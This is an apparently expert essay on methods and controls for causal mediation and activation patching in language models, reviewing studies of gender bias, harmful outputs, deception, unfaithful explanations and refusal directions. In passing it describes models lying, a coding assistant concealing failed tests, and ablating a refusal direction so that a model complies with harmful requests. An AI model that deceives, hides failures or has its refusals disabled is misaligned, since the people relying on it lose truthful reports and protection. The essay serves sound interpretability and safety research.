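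The term "natural indirect effect" is easy to misread because it has two definitions. Pearl uses it for what Robins and Greenland call the pure indirect effect, while VanderWeele uses it for the version that starts from the other condition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele because removal patches are more common in current practice. Two papers could therefore both report the "natural indirect effect" of this head and give values that differ by a factor of 13. A report needs to include the reference prompt or the formula.

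It should also state the scale. The same four probabilities give shares of 17 and 72 percent in log-odds, which are close to what a logit difference measures.

### Assumptions a network makes easier to meet

No doctor can observe $Y(1, M(0))$ directly. A doctor would have to find out how much aspirin a patient takes without the drug, then give the same patient the drug and exactly that much aspirin, with nothing else changed in between. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomized crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

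Researchers commonly assume that the amount of aspirin a patient would take without the drug is unrelated to how that patient would respond to the drug at any given dose of aspirin. No randomized experiment could test this, because nobody can observe both facts about one patient. Naimi and colleagues (2014) review a long debate in epidemiology about whether natural effects are worth estimating at all, in which this "cross-world" assumption is one of the main complaints. Researchers must also assume that they have measured every factor, such as general health, that affects both aspirin use and recovery. The drug must not cause any such factor, a condition that *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) connects to the "recanting witness" criterion.

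Someone with a model's weights can skip most of this, because they can measure $Y(1, M(0))$ directly with a removal patch. The next-token result is exact for that pair of prompts.

The recanting witness takes a different form in a transformer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream carries a head's input around that head to later layers, so every component has a bypass that responds to the same prompt. In a medical study, such a bypass could make the natural effects impossible to recover. A patch still computes them exactly, but the component nearly always has something to interact with.

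Pearl also defined effects along a single path, where a change reaches each later step only through chosen links and every other input keeps its reference value. He gave a simple case in which observational data could not recover such an effect, even without hidden common causes. Path patching computes these effects in a neural network.

### Choices that remain

Researchers have to choose what to count as the mediator, because rerunning the model doesn't determine it. The whole residual stream after any layer trivially carries 100 percent of the prompt's effect, while a single neuron may carry almost nothing even if the behavior depends on a group that includes it.

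A small direct effect means that the prompt has little influence without the mediator's response, but it does not establish that the response produces the behavior. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) treats a small direct effect as a sign that the mediator captures most of the effect and is a promising target for intervention. In the phishing example, the direct effect is small, at 10 points out of 75, but inserting the head's activation adds only 5 points.

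The shares of an effect attributed to several components need not add up to 100 percent. When the model needs two heads at once, for example, patching out either one removes the whole effect, so each has a share of 100 percent. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect of removing a set of components equals the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every group of two or more. Measuring components one at a time can't determine these interaction terms.

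The extra terms can be large enough to reverse an effect. For example, removing the 118 heads outside the GPT-2 name circuit lowered the score by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was absent.

For one component, the interaction is

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ is how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, $\delta_B$ is how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the later computation. The two indirect effects therefore agree when the prompts are nearly identical or the later layers are close to linear. This also limits what some benchmarks can establish. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 small transformers that researchers had compiled from hand-written programs for testing interpretability methods. In 99 of them, the interaction was effectively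 zero everywhere, so a method could do well on those models without ever meeting the problem.

Finally, the total effect includes the effect of every difference between the prompts. A head that responds to the office vocabulary of "security training", rather than to the legitimacy of the purpose, could account for much of the total effect, and the formulas would not reveal this. A control pair of prompts that differ in vocabulary but not in legitimacy would help detect such a head.

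### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the method to language models. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, here about 93. They tested 2,873 prompts, made by combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 Small and 225 in the largest version, but only 0.12 in a model with random weights, so the gender bias came from training.

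They then left "nurse" in the prompt and gave selected neurons the values they would have had with "man", which is an insertion patch. Patching the top 4 percent of neurons matched the effect of patching all of them. More than half of these were in the word embeddings and the first layer, where one would expect the model to represent the word itself. Some of the effect may therefore reflect replacing "nurse" with "man" more than any stereotype about nurses.

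The attention experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming", and changed "she" to "he". Ten of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads together matched the effect of all 144. The main results exclude sentences whose total effect was negative or in the bottom quarter of the positive effects. This exclusion raised the average effect in GPT-2 Small from 0.12 to 0.25, so the ten-head result applies to sentences where the bias was fairly clear.

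The heads acted almost independently. The sum of their separate effects was within about 11 percent of the joint effect in every model, and the direct and indirect effects nearly summed to the total. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, which differed by one pronoun and so left little room for interaction. This near-independence isn't a general property of attention heads.

The neurons behaved very differently. In GPT-2 Small, their separate effects summed to 4.0, but replacing them all had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce each other. Some of the gap probably comes from measuring effects as ratios, because independent effects then multiply. Many tiny effects that sum to 4.0 would compound to about 54 even if no neuron influenced any other. But Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other measures of bias, so the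 ratio scale may not explain the whole gap.

### Harmful and deceptive outputs

In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) applied mediation analysis to six Qwen and Llama models with one to seven billion parameters. They paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one that differed in a few keywords, copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful run, and measured how much closer this moved the next-token distribution to that of the harmless run. The feed-forward parts of late layers had the largest effects, while most attention parts had effects near zero. They conclude that harmful content arises mainly from failures in those late feed-forward parts.

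I would be wary of that conclusion for several reasons.

Components can get high scores even when the model produces nothing harmful. If a model refuses to write a bomb tutorial but writes the harmless counterpart, the components behind the refusal will get high scores. The pairs also change the topic, not just the harm. One pair replaces "bomb" with "book". In a case study of that pair, the model's most likely next token after the bomb prompt was "calor", and patching late layers changed it to tokens such as "shelter". None of these tokens is recognizably the start of a refusal or a tutorial. A control pair with two harmless topics, such as a cake and a book, would show how much of the effect comes from the topic alone.

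The layer results are also hard to reconcile with the described procedure, which replaces every activation in a layer at every position. After such a patch, later layers receive no information from the harmful prompt, so a patch at any layer should close the whole gap. Yet the reported effects were near zero in the middle layers and negative in the last. Perhaps the patch replaced only some of the activations, or the tokens in the two prompts didn't line up. Until this discrepancy is explained, the study is weak evidence about where harmful output originates.

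*The Point of No Return* (2026) has better controls. It studies the sentence in a model's reasoning where the model commits to deceiving. The experimenters replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with those from honest runs, which cut the likelihood of the deceptive sentence by 57.6 percent in a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. Replacing random heads cut it by 10.4 percent, and replacing heads matched by layer cut it by 12.4 percent. The experimenters chose the heads beforehand on separate validation data, so the result is unlikely to come from a lucky selection.

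However, shuffling the donor activations still gave a reduction of 32.5 percent, so more than half of the effect may not depend on what the matching honest run contained. The patch also copies honest activations into deceptive runs, so its effect includes any interaction with the rest of the deceptive run. Copying the same heads' activations from deceptive runs into honest ones would show how much effect they have without that context.

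Other studies of lying use ablations that don't estimate a natural effect. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) zeroes components and blocks attention to and from "dummy tokens", the content-free tokens before the reply. Across 200 examples, blocking these routes at about layers 10 to 15 made the model worse at lying, and a comparison with truthful prompts suggested that the routes were specific to lying. This is evidence that the routes matter, but it doesn't measure the share of a lying instruction's effect that passes through those tokens, because zero is not the value that a truthful prompt would have produced.

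Partial mediation is also easy to overstate. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), ablating a direction associated with harm lowered the refusal rate from about 94 to 60 percent. The paper calls the direction's layer "a causal locus at which the model's safety behavior is determined". But the model still refused most of the time without that direction, so other routes must have been sufficient to produce refusals on those prompts.

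A component can also closely track an unsafe condition but carry little or none of its effect. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put harmful financial advice in the prompt and found broad misalignment in 20.3 percent of answers when the framing invited the model to continue in the same way, and in none when the framing was neutral. The experimenters found a direction that responded specifically to the combination of harmful content and framing, more strongly than any of 100 random directions. Steering against it at three increasing strengths lowered misalignment to 12.5, 12.5 and 18.8 percent, which was no better than steering with control directions. Steering toward it didn't produce misalignment. They therefore describe the direction only as a correlate.

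### Locating a cause and choosing an edit

A company that finds a component with a large indirect effect will probably want to modify that component. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this is a good way to choose what to modify. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. For each fact, they added noise to the subject of the sentence, restored the original activations in a few neighboring feed-forward layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. This is a type of insertion patch called causal tracing. Separately, they used the editing method ROME to change the weights of one layer so that the model would state a chosen falsehood instead.

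If facts are easiest to change where tracing locates them, editing success should correlate positively with the tracing results. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME edits, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

Part of the reason is that ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these variants, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variation in success on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The experiments cover only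 short factual sentences, so they leave open whether the same holds for unsafe behavior.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has built up at other layers. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing tests where the model carries a fact during an ordinary run, while editing tests where a change to the weights can make it output something else. The success or failure of an edit is therefore weak evidence for or against a claim about where the fact is located.

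The phishing example has the same property. Replacing the head's activation on the training prompt lowers the probability of the email from 80 to 15 percent. Replacing the activations along every other route instead, and leaving the head alone, lowers it slightly more, to 10 percent, even though the head accounts for 87 percent of the effect when measured by a removal patch.

Ganguli and Moraffah also used their results to defend the models, steering the three layers with the largest effects toward harmless activations. This improved the models' defense by about 4 percent. To test whether the mediation analysis helped, researchers would have to steer three layers with small effects at the same strength and compare the models' refusals of harmful requests and their answers to ordinary ones.

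## Ruling out interventions that work for the wrong reason

The results on fact editing show that an intervention can control an output from a layer that tracing had not identified as important. Likewise, if removing a direction stops the coding assistant from concealing failed tests, the assistant may still never have used that direction before the edit. The effect could also come from the size of the edit or from the procedure used to find the direction. Ruling out each of these explanations requires a separate control.

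### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Suppose two numbers make up part of an activation in the phishing example. The first is 1 when the user gives a legitimate purpose and −1 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. Raising the second makes the model much more likely to write the email, but it is always 0 on ordinary prompts. The two numbers are therefore (1, 0) on the "security training" prompt and (−1, 0) on the "personal revenge" prompt. Neither number explains why the model complies with one prompt and refuses the other, so some other part of the model must be responsible.

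Copying the first number from the training run into the revenge run changes nothing, because no later layer responds to it. Copying the second changes nothing because it is 0 in both runs. But copying along the diagonal between them does change the output, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated. A patch along a unit vector $v$ gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v^\top h_{\text{donor}} - v^\top h)\,v.$$

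With $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, $h = (-1, 0)$ and $h_{\text{donor}} = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 1)$. The second number now has a value it never takes in ordinary runs, and the model writes the email. This looks like success to the investigator, because a single direction differs between the two prompts and patching it controls the behavior. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The patch violates one of the assumptions Lin and Liu list for patching, which is that a patch doesn't activate a route that is inactive in ordinary runs.

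Feed-forward layers can have many such directions. In GPT-2 Small, each of these layers turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on anything later. Activations along many of these dimensions may still vary with the prompt.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the GPT-2 name task, where the correct answer depends on which of two positions holds the repeated name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction along which patching changes the answer most. They then removed the part of that direction that has no effect on later layers and patched along what remained. In the two-number example, this leaves only the second number, and the effect disappears.

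The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100 percent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the patch copied | Feed-forward part of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

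The feed-forward direction depends heavily on its disconnected part, and copying the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passes an approximate version of the same test. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part that the three name movers can't use to decide where to attend.

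The misleading direction also worked well on test sentences with names, objects, places and templates that weren't in the training sentences, so testing on new prompts did not reveal the problem. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

The illusion may also explain the puzzle about fact editing. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues used interventions on a single direction to approximate the weight changes made by the editing method ROME. Once they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the interventions almost never produced the new fact. An edit can therefore work by activating a pathway in a layer that wasn't involved in recalling the fact.

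### The reply and the state of the dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, accept Makelov et al.'s account of the geometry but reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that activations will naturally vary along disconnected directions, and that a patch that exploits this variation reveals something about how the network represents information.

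Wu and colleagues also argue that the removal test rejects sound directions. Makelov and colleagues built a toy network that turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The third number carries the signal. According to Wu and colleagues, removing the disconnected part of that third direction leaves only 20 percent of its effect, so the test would classify it as an illusion.

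That calculation shortens the direction without scaling it back to unit length. Rescaling eliminates the loss, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss larger. If the input is 1 and the donor's input is 5, the rescaled patch gives $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5, the full effect. The misleading diagonal of the first two numbers also passes, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction, and both remainders lie along it. So the toy network can't show whether the test is any good. For a real feed-forward layer, the algebra shows that if two runs differ only along the tested direction, the rescaled test exactly preserves the patch's effect on the layer's output.

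The objections to the experiments are stronger. The feed-forward direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can halve the log-odds by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing any answers. But GPT-2 usually prefers the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 47 percent drop in the log-odds leaves about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that several components often contribute to the same task, so three such contributions would be enough to change the answer.

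In the experiments on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and didn't test it on others. Wu and colleagues are right that many directions could pass such a test without representing anything general. This weakens the evidence from factual recall but doesn't affect the name task. The two sides may disagree less now, because the bibliography of *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) lists Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as an author of the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

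More recent work has turned to how often the problem occurs and how to detect it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. If $w$ is the gradient of the score and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two activations, a patch along a unit direction $d$ has an effect of about

$$(w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta).$$

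Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w^\top\Delta$, which is approximately the effect of patching the whole activation. In the phishing example, patching along one diagonal pushes the output toward the email and patching along the other pushes it away just as strongly, so patching the whole activation has no effect. Patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation only when the remaining directions together push the output the opposite way.

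The usual DAS objective rewards larger effects, so it tends to find such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this objective on the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has the same effect as changing the entire prompt. On a film-review task, a single learned direction had two to nearly five times that effect in six small models. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed the objective to reward matching the whole effect instead of exceeding it. They also examined 4,630 places inside the networks where copying the whole activation had no detectable effect. DAS found a significant effect at 4,300 of them, although most were small.

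One recommended check is to report the effect of patching the whole activation next to the effect of every learned patch. If patching the whole activation does nothing, a successful patch along a learned direction isn't evidence that the model uses that location. Because a component may matter only in combination with another, the check also includes patching it together with a second region and using the larger of the two effects.

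This comparison measures only the size of an effect. It flags the misleading direction in GPT-2, but it also flags the residual-stream direction that passed the other tests, because 141 percent is more than 124. It would miss the illusion in the toy network, where the misleading diagonal has exactly the same effect as the whole activation.

### Planting a pathway to test the detectors

Nobody knows in advance which successful patches on a real model work for the wrong reason, so it is hard to measure how well a detector finds them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to four models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every prompt in the benchmark, so the models answer as before. Switching a pathway off shows whether an intervention depended on it.

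Comparing patched activations with ordinary ones at the patched layer alone is not enough to detect a bad patch. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures did worse than guessing. Given one successful intervention that used a planted pathway and one that didn't, they ranked the one using the planted pathway as more unusual only 21 to 46 percent of the time. The misleading interventions often needed only a small change to the activation, while genuine ones changed it more.

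Liu and Chen had more success by examining how the intervention affects later neurons. Their detector repeats the intervention but forces each later neuron to stay within the range it has in ordinary runs that give the same answer. If the intervention then loses most of its effect, that effect depended on unusual activity. The detector ranked pairs correctly 82 to 100 percent of the time when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, it ranked only 39 to 70 percent of pairs correctly in the three larger models. A version that also looks for unusual combinations did better in several cases, but no version was reliable in every case.

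On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes relied mainly on a planted pathway when that pathway used neurons outside their normal ranges. In GPT-2, a training penalty for unusual downstream activity cut this share from nearly all to under 5 percent. The penalty worked much less well when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions the model really used. DAS then succeeded less often, but over 90 percent of its remaining successes on this task still relied on planted pathways.

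The results are more reassuring in unmodified models, where at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was a restricted version of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on a grammar task depended on such neurons. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nothing was planted in the unmodified models and self-repair can distort the measurement.

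The same detection threshold caught 80 to 94 percent of the planted pathways with out-of-range neurons, but no more than 2.6 percent of those where only the combination was unusual. The low detection rate in unmodified models is therefore good evidence against the first kind of hidden pathway but almost no evidence against the second.

Such illusions are known to be possible, and a search that optimizes for effect size will readily use a hidden pathway when one exists. It is still unclear how often ordinary models contain such a pathway. The concern is greatest for learned directions, because a patch that copies a whole activation gives the search less freedom.

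### Scrambled labels and edit sizes

A direction can also have an effect that has little to do with the property in its label. Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested this in *What Would Falsify It?* with a cause he planted in the prompt. The experiment concerns how a model explains an answer it has already given. The model might draw on whatever produced the answer, or it might make up a plausible story from the answer alone.

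Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. But when asked to explain their answers, the models attributed them to the cue in only 0.4 to 6.4 percent of explanations.

Eftekharizadeh then looked for the cue inside the models. In Llama-3.2-3B, he fitted directions to the changes in activation that occurred when the cue named a different option. On held-out questions, these directions accounted for about 95 percent of the variation ($R^2 = 0.95$). He then removed the relevant direction from the activation where the model gives its answer and measured how the first word of the later explanation changed. The answer stayed fixed, so the result concerns only the explanation.

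Removing the direction had only 0.28 percent of the effect of changing the cue, but the effect was statistically clear. In all three repetitions, it was also larger than the effect of a random direction drawn to match the usual spread of activations. Many studies would have tested no further and reported that the explanation uses the cue.

The next control repeated the whole fitting procedure with scrambled labels, which no longer showed which option each cue had named. The resulting directions reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that this share had to be clearly below half, so the claim failed. Subtracting the scrambled effect leaves an effect about 0.1 percent as large as that of changing the cue.

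The scrambled control may be stricter than it looks. It uses the same activation changes, and nearly all the variation in them comes from the options the cues named, so a scrambled direction is probably a mixture of directions for different options rather than something unrelated to the cue. The result is strong evidence that the effect doesn't depend on having the right pair of options, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that the explanation uses some information from the cue. Eftekharizadeh likewise concludes only that these tests did not establish such use.

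A related control for patching is to use a donor run with a different cue. Copying activations from the answering stage into the explanation stage moved the explanation by 0.194 when the donor run contained the original cue and by 0.189 when it contained a different one. Almost any donor would apparently have had a similar effect, so the movement isn't evidence that the patch carried the cue. *The Point of No Return* had a similar problem, since shuffled donors reproduced more than half of its effect on deception.

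Two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different sizes, so matching their lengths does not ensure a fair comparison, although researchers often assume it does. Removing a direction $v$ from activation $h$ changes the activation by $|v^\top h|$, which depends on how far $h$ already extends along $v$. Swapping in the component along $v$ from a donor activation changes it by $|v^\top(h_{\text{donor}} - h)|$.

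In Llama-3.2-3B, the typical edit along the scrambled direction was 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the edit along the cue direction, so the comparison between them was fair. The edit along the random direction was about 1.9 times as large and still had less effect.

Edit sizes mattered more in a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, which produced the study's only pass. Swapping the cue direction had a clear effect (0.05 percent of the effect of changing the cue) and met every condition set in advance. But the edits along the cue direction were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one. A larger edit can have a larger effect whatever the direction represents. Removing the cue direction from the same model, a test in which the edit sizes were comparable, had no clear effect. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass together with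 this problem and doesn't change the conditions afterward. Resolving the problem would require repeating the swap with edits of equal size.

Changing the cue changed both which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the answer, so even a perfect result couldn't have separated the effects of these two changes.

SAEs add a further complication, because replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction changes the model even if nobody edits a latent. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe an edit that avoids this:

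$$h' = h + W_{\text{out}}(z' - z).$$

The intervention adds only the difference between the edited latents $z'$ and the original latents $z$, so it preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. A null edit, where $z' = z$, should therefore leave the output unchanged. If the output changes, the software is altering something else.

### Scoring a circuit

Investigators who propose a whole circuit need to show that its components together produce the behavior. The most common criteria are faithfulness, completeness and minimality, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* credits to work from 2022. Let $F(C)$ be the model's score with everything outside circuit $C$ ablated, and $F(M)$ the full model's score.

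- A circuit is faithful if $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$. This is a narrower meaning than Jacovi and Goldberg's, since it compares only scores.
- It is complete if the circuit and the full model respond alike to damage, so that $F(C \setminus K)$ is close to $F(M \setminus K)$ for every group $K$ of components in the circuit.
- It is minimal if every component matters in some situation. For each component there must be a group $K$ such that removing the component makes a large difference once $K$ is gone.

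Suppose two components, A and B, can each make the model comply with the phishing request. A circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful because it still produces the email. It isn't complete, because removing A stops the circuit from producing the email, while the full model still produces it using B. The circuit containing both is complete. It is also minimal because each component matters once the other is removed, even though removing either one alone changes nothing. An investigator who measures only faithfulness would accept the circuit containing only A and might wrongly expect disabling A to stop the model from complying.

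Researchers can rarely check completeness fully. The 26 heads of the GPT-2 name circuit can be combined into about 67 million subsets, so they have to test a sample.

Faithfulness scores also depend on how the investigator ablates the rest of the model. Suppose the full model's score is 4, of which the circuit contributes 2 and an outside component contributes 2 on every prompt. Replacing the outside component with its average leaves the score at 4, so the circuit looks 100 percent faithful. Replacing it with zero lowers the score to 2, so the circuit looks only 50 percent faithful. Using the average preserves anything that is constant across prompts and therefore tests whether the circuit explains differences between prompts, while using zero tests whether the circuit can produce the whole score by itself.

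Miller, Chughtai and Saunders drew attention to this problem in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). In Eftekharizadeh's summary, faithfulness scores reflect the researchers' choices as much as the circuit. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat an ablation result as evidence only about the chosen ablation. If a circuit scores 90 percent under one reasonable ablation and 40 percent under another, both figures belong in the report.

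How much of the model a test disturbs also matters. Asiaee gives the example of swapping each part of a proposed explanation with a probability of either 10 or 50 percent. The 50 percent test is far more demanding, so a score from one test can't be substituted for a score from the other.

### Several explanations can pass

A circuit may satisfy every criterion and still not be the only plausible explanation. In the example above, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are equally faithful. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) examined networks small enough to list every candidate explanation and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behavior and that several algorithms could fit the same network.

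Makelov and colleagues' toy network has the same ambiguity. Rotating its three internal coordinates can put the "misleading" diagonal in the role of the third number and make the third number part of a misleading pair. Both descriptions fit the network's inputs and outputs equally well. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, and that is a good reason to prefer the simpler description there.

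Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which explanations the evidence leaves open. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetized. More weighing won't distinguish them, but a magnet will. The equivalent test for A and B is to remove both and then restore each in turn. This shows that each is sufficient, so the claim should be about the pair.

The problem becomes much worse when investigators can choose how to translate activations into the variables of an algorithm. Suppose someone claims that the model first computes "legitimate purpose", then "harmful request", and then decides. To test this, they map activations to those two variables, change one of the variables, translate the result back into an activation, and check whether the model does what the algorithm predicts. DAS is a simple version of this method with a linear mapping.

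Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on the mapping between them. As long as the activation retains enough information about the prompt, a sufficiently flexible mapping can itself calculate the variable the algorithm needs, then select an activation that leads to the predicted output. A perfect test result is therefore no evidence of how the model reaches its decision.

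Requiring a linear mapping makes the test more informative, but only if the model encodes the variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. Linear mappings can also mislead. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote an earlier benchmark in which DAS, which uses a linear mapping, found effects at every position even in a newly initialized model. A useful check is to fit the same mapping to a network with random weights, and also to an algorithm that nobody believes the model uses. If these fit nearly as well as the original, the mapping itself probably accounts for most of the fit.

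### New prompts and tests chosen along the way

A test with a 5 percent false-positive rate will by chance flag about 50 of every 1,000 components that have no effect. Eftekharizadeh dealt with this by dividing his questions into three sets. He used the first to develop the method, the second to settle remaining choices such as the layer, and the third for a single final test. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the cue direction had an estimated effect of 0.18 percent on the second set, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the third set, the estimate was −0.06 percent and the interval included zero.

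Testing a finding on new questions from the same template guards against luck, but it can't show whether the finding holds elsewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing circuits on new families of prompts and patching unrelated states as a control. For the coding assistant, the new prompts could include other programming languages, longer sessions and tests that fail for different reasons. But the misleading direction in GPT-2 also worked on new templates, so testing on new prompts doesn't replace a search for hidden pathways.

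Investigators also tend to look more closely at whatever seems to be going wrong, which is sensible but biases the average. Suppose that 90 percent of donor prompts are in English, and a patch closes 50 percent of the gap with English donors and 10 percent with donors in other languages. The true average is 46 percent. An investigator who notices the failures and draws 55 percent of donors from other languages will get 28 percent.

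Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, corrects this by weighting each result. The weight is the probability of choosing that intervention under the original plan, divided by its probability under the current one. Here the English results get a weight of $0.90/0.45 = 2$ and the others get $0.10/0.55 = 0.18$, which brings the average back to 46 percent. The investigator can change the plan after any result but must fix the probabilities before seeing the next one. Always drawing part of the sample from the original plan limits the weights, so if that part is half, no weight can exceed 2.

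Repeated checking requires a different correction. One of the methods Asiaee uses works like a bet against each possible value $m$ of the true average. The bettor starts with 1 unit, and after $n$ results has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t (B_t - m)\big),$$

where $B_t$ is the result of test $t$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda_t$ is a stake chosen before that test. If $m$ is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5 percent. The investigator can therefore discard any value of $m$ against which the bettor has reached 20 units. The values that remain form a confidence interval that stays valid however often someone looks at it. When Asiaee applied the method to circuits in GPT-2, some apparent differences between methods turned out to lack statistical support.

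These guarantees cover only the average that the investigator chose to measure. If a patch works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, the estimate of its effect will be very precise but won't show what normally causes the behavior.

### Controls in order

The early controls are inexpensive and can end an investigation quickly. The later ones matter mainly for stronger claims.

1. Run a null edit, such as patching an activation with itself. The output should not change. This protects the claim that the effect comes from the edit and not from the software.
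2. Compare the component with random ones from the same layer, or the direction with random ones that match the usual spread of activations. This protects the claim that this component matters more than an arbitrary one.
3. Measure how far each intervention moves the activation, and repeat any uneven comparison with edits of equal size. This protects the claim that the difference comes from where the edit was made and not from how large it was.
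4. Refit the direction with scrambled labels, or use a donor with a different value of the property. This protects the claim that the effect depends on the property in the label.
5. Patch the whole activation, and remove any part of a learned direction that can't affect later layers. This protects the claim that the model uses the direction in ordinary runs.
6. Repeat the intervention while keeping later neurons within their ordinary ranges. This protects the claim that the effect follows a pathway the model normally uses, although unusual combinations of neurons may escape detection.
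7. Score a proposed circuit with at least two kinds of ablation, and remove groups of its components from both the circuit and the full model. This protects the claim that the circuit accounts for the behavior.
8. Search again from different starting points, and fit any mapping to a random network and an implausible algorithm. This protects the claim that the explanation is better than its rivals.
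9. Plant a known cause in a copy of the model and check that the method finds it. This protects the claim that a negative result means something.
10. Test the final claim once on new kinds of prompts, with a stopping rule and any weights fixed in advance. This protects the claim that the result holds beyond the prompts that suggested it.

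## Two proposed causes under test: refusal directions and emergent misalignment

Several research groups have tested two proposed internal causes with controls like these. One is a direction that makes a chat model refuse harmful requests. The other is a small set of directions and SAE latents that cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Each proposal began with an intervention that worked very well. Later studies mostly confirmed the effects but found the explanations too simple.

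### One direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between each model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing that direction largely disabled refusal on a test set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues concluded that this single direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

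The two tests support strong claims about those models and prompts, but neither rules out other directions with the same effects. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two signals exceeds 1. A harmful request sets each signal to 0.6, and a harmless one sets both to 0. Removing either signal from the harmful run lowers the sum to 0.6, so the model complies. Adding 1.2 to either signal in the harmless run makes the model refuse. Someone who had found only the first signal would have excellent evidence that it controls refusal, but couldn't tell from these tests whether another signal does too.

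Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that real models do have many such directions. They searched for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every direction in the cone

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \text{not all zero}\Big\}$$

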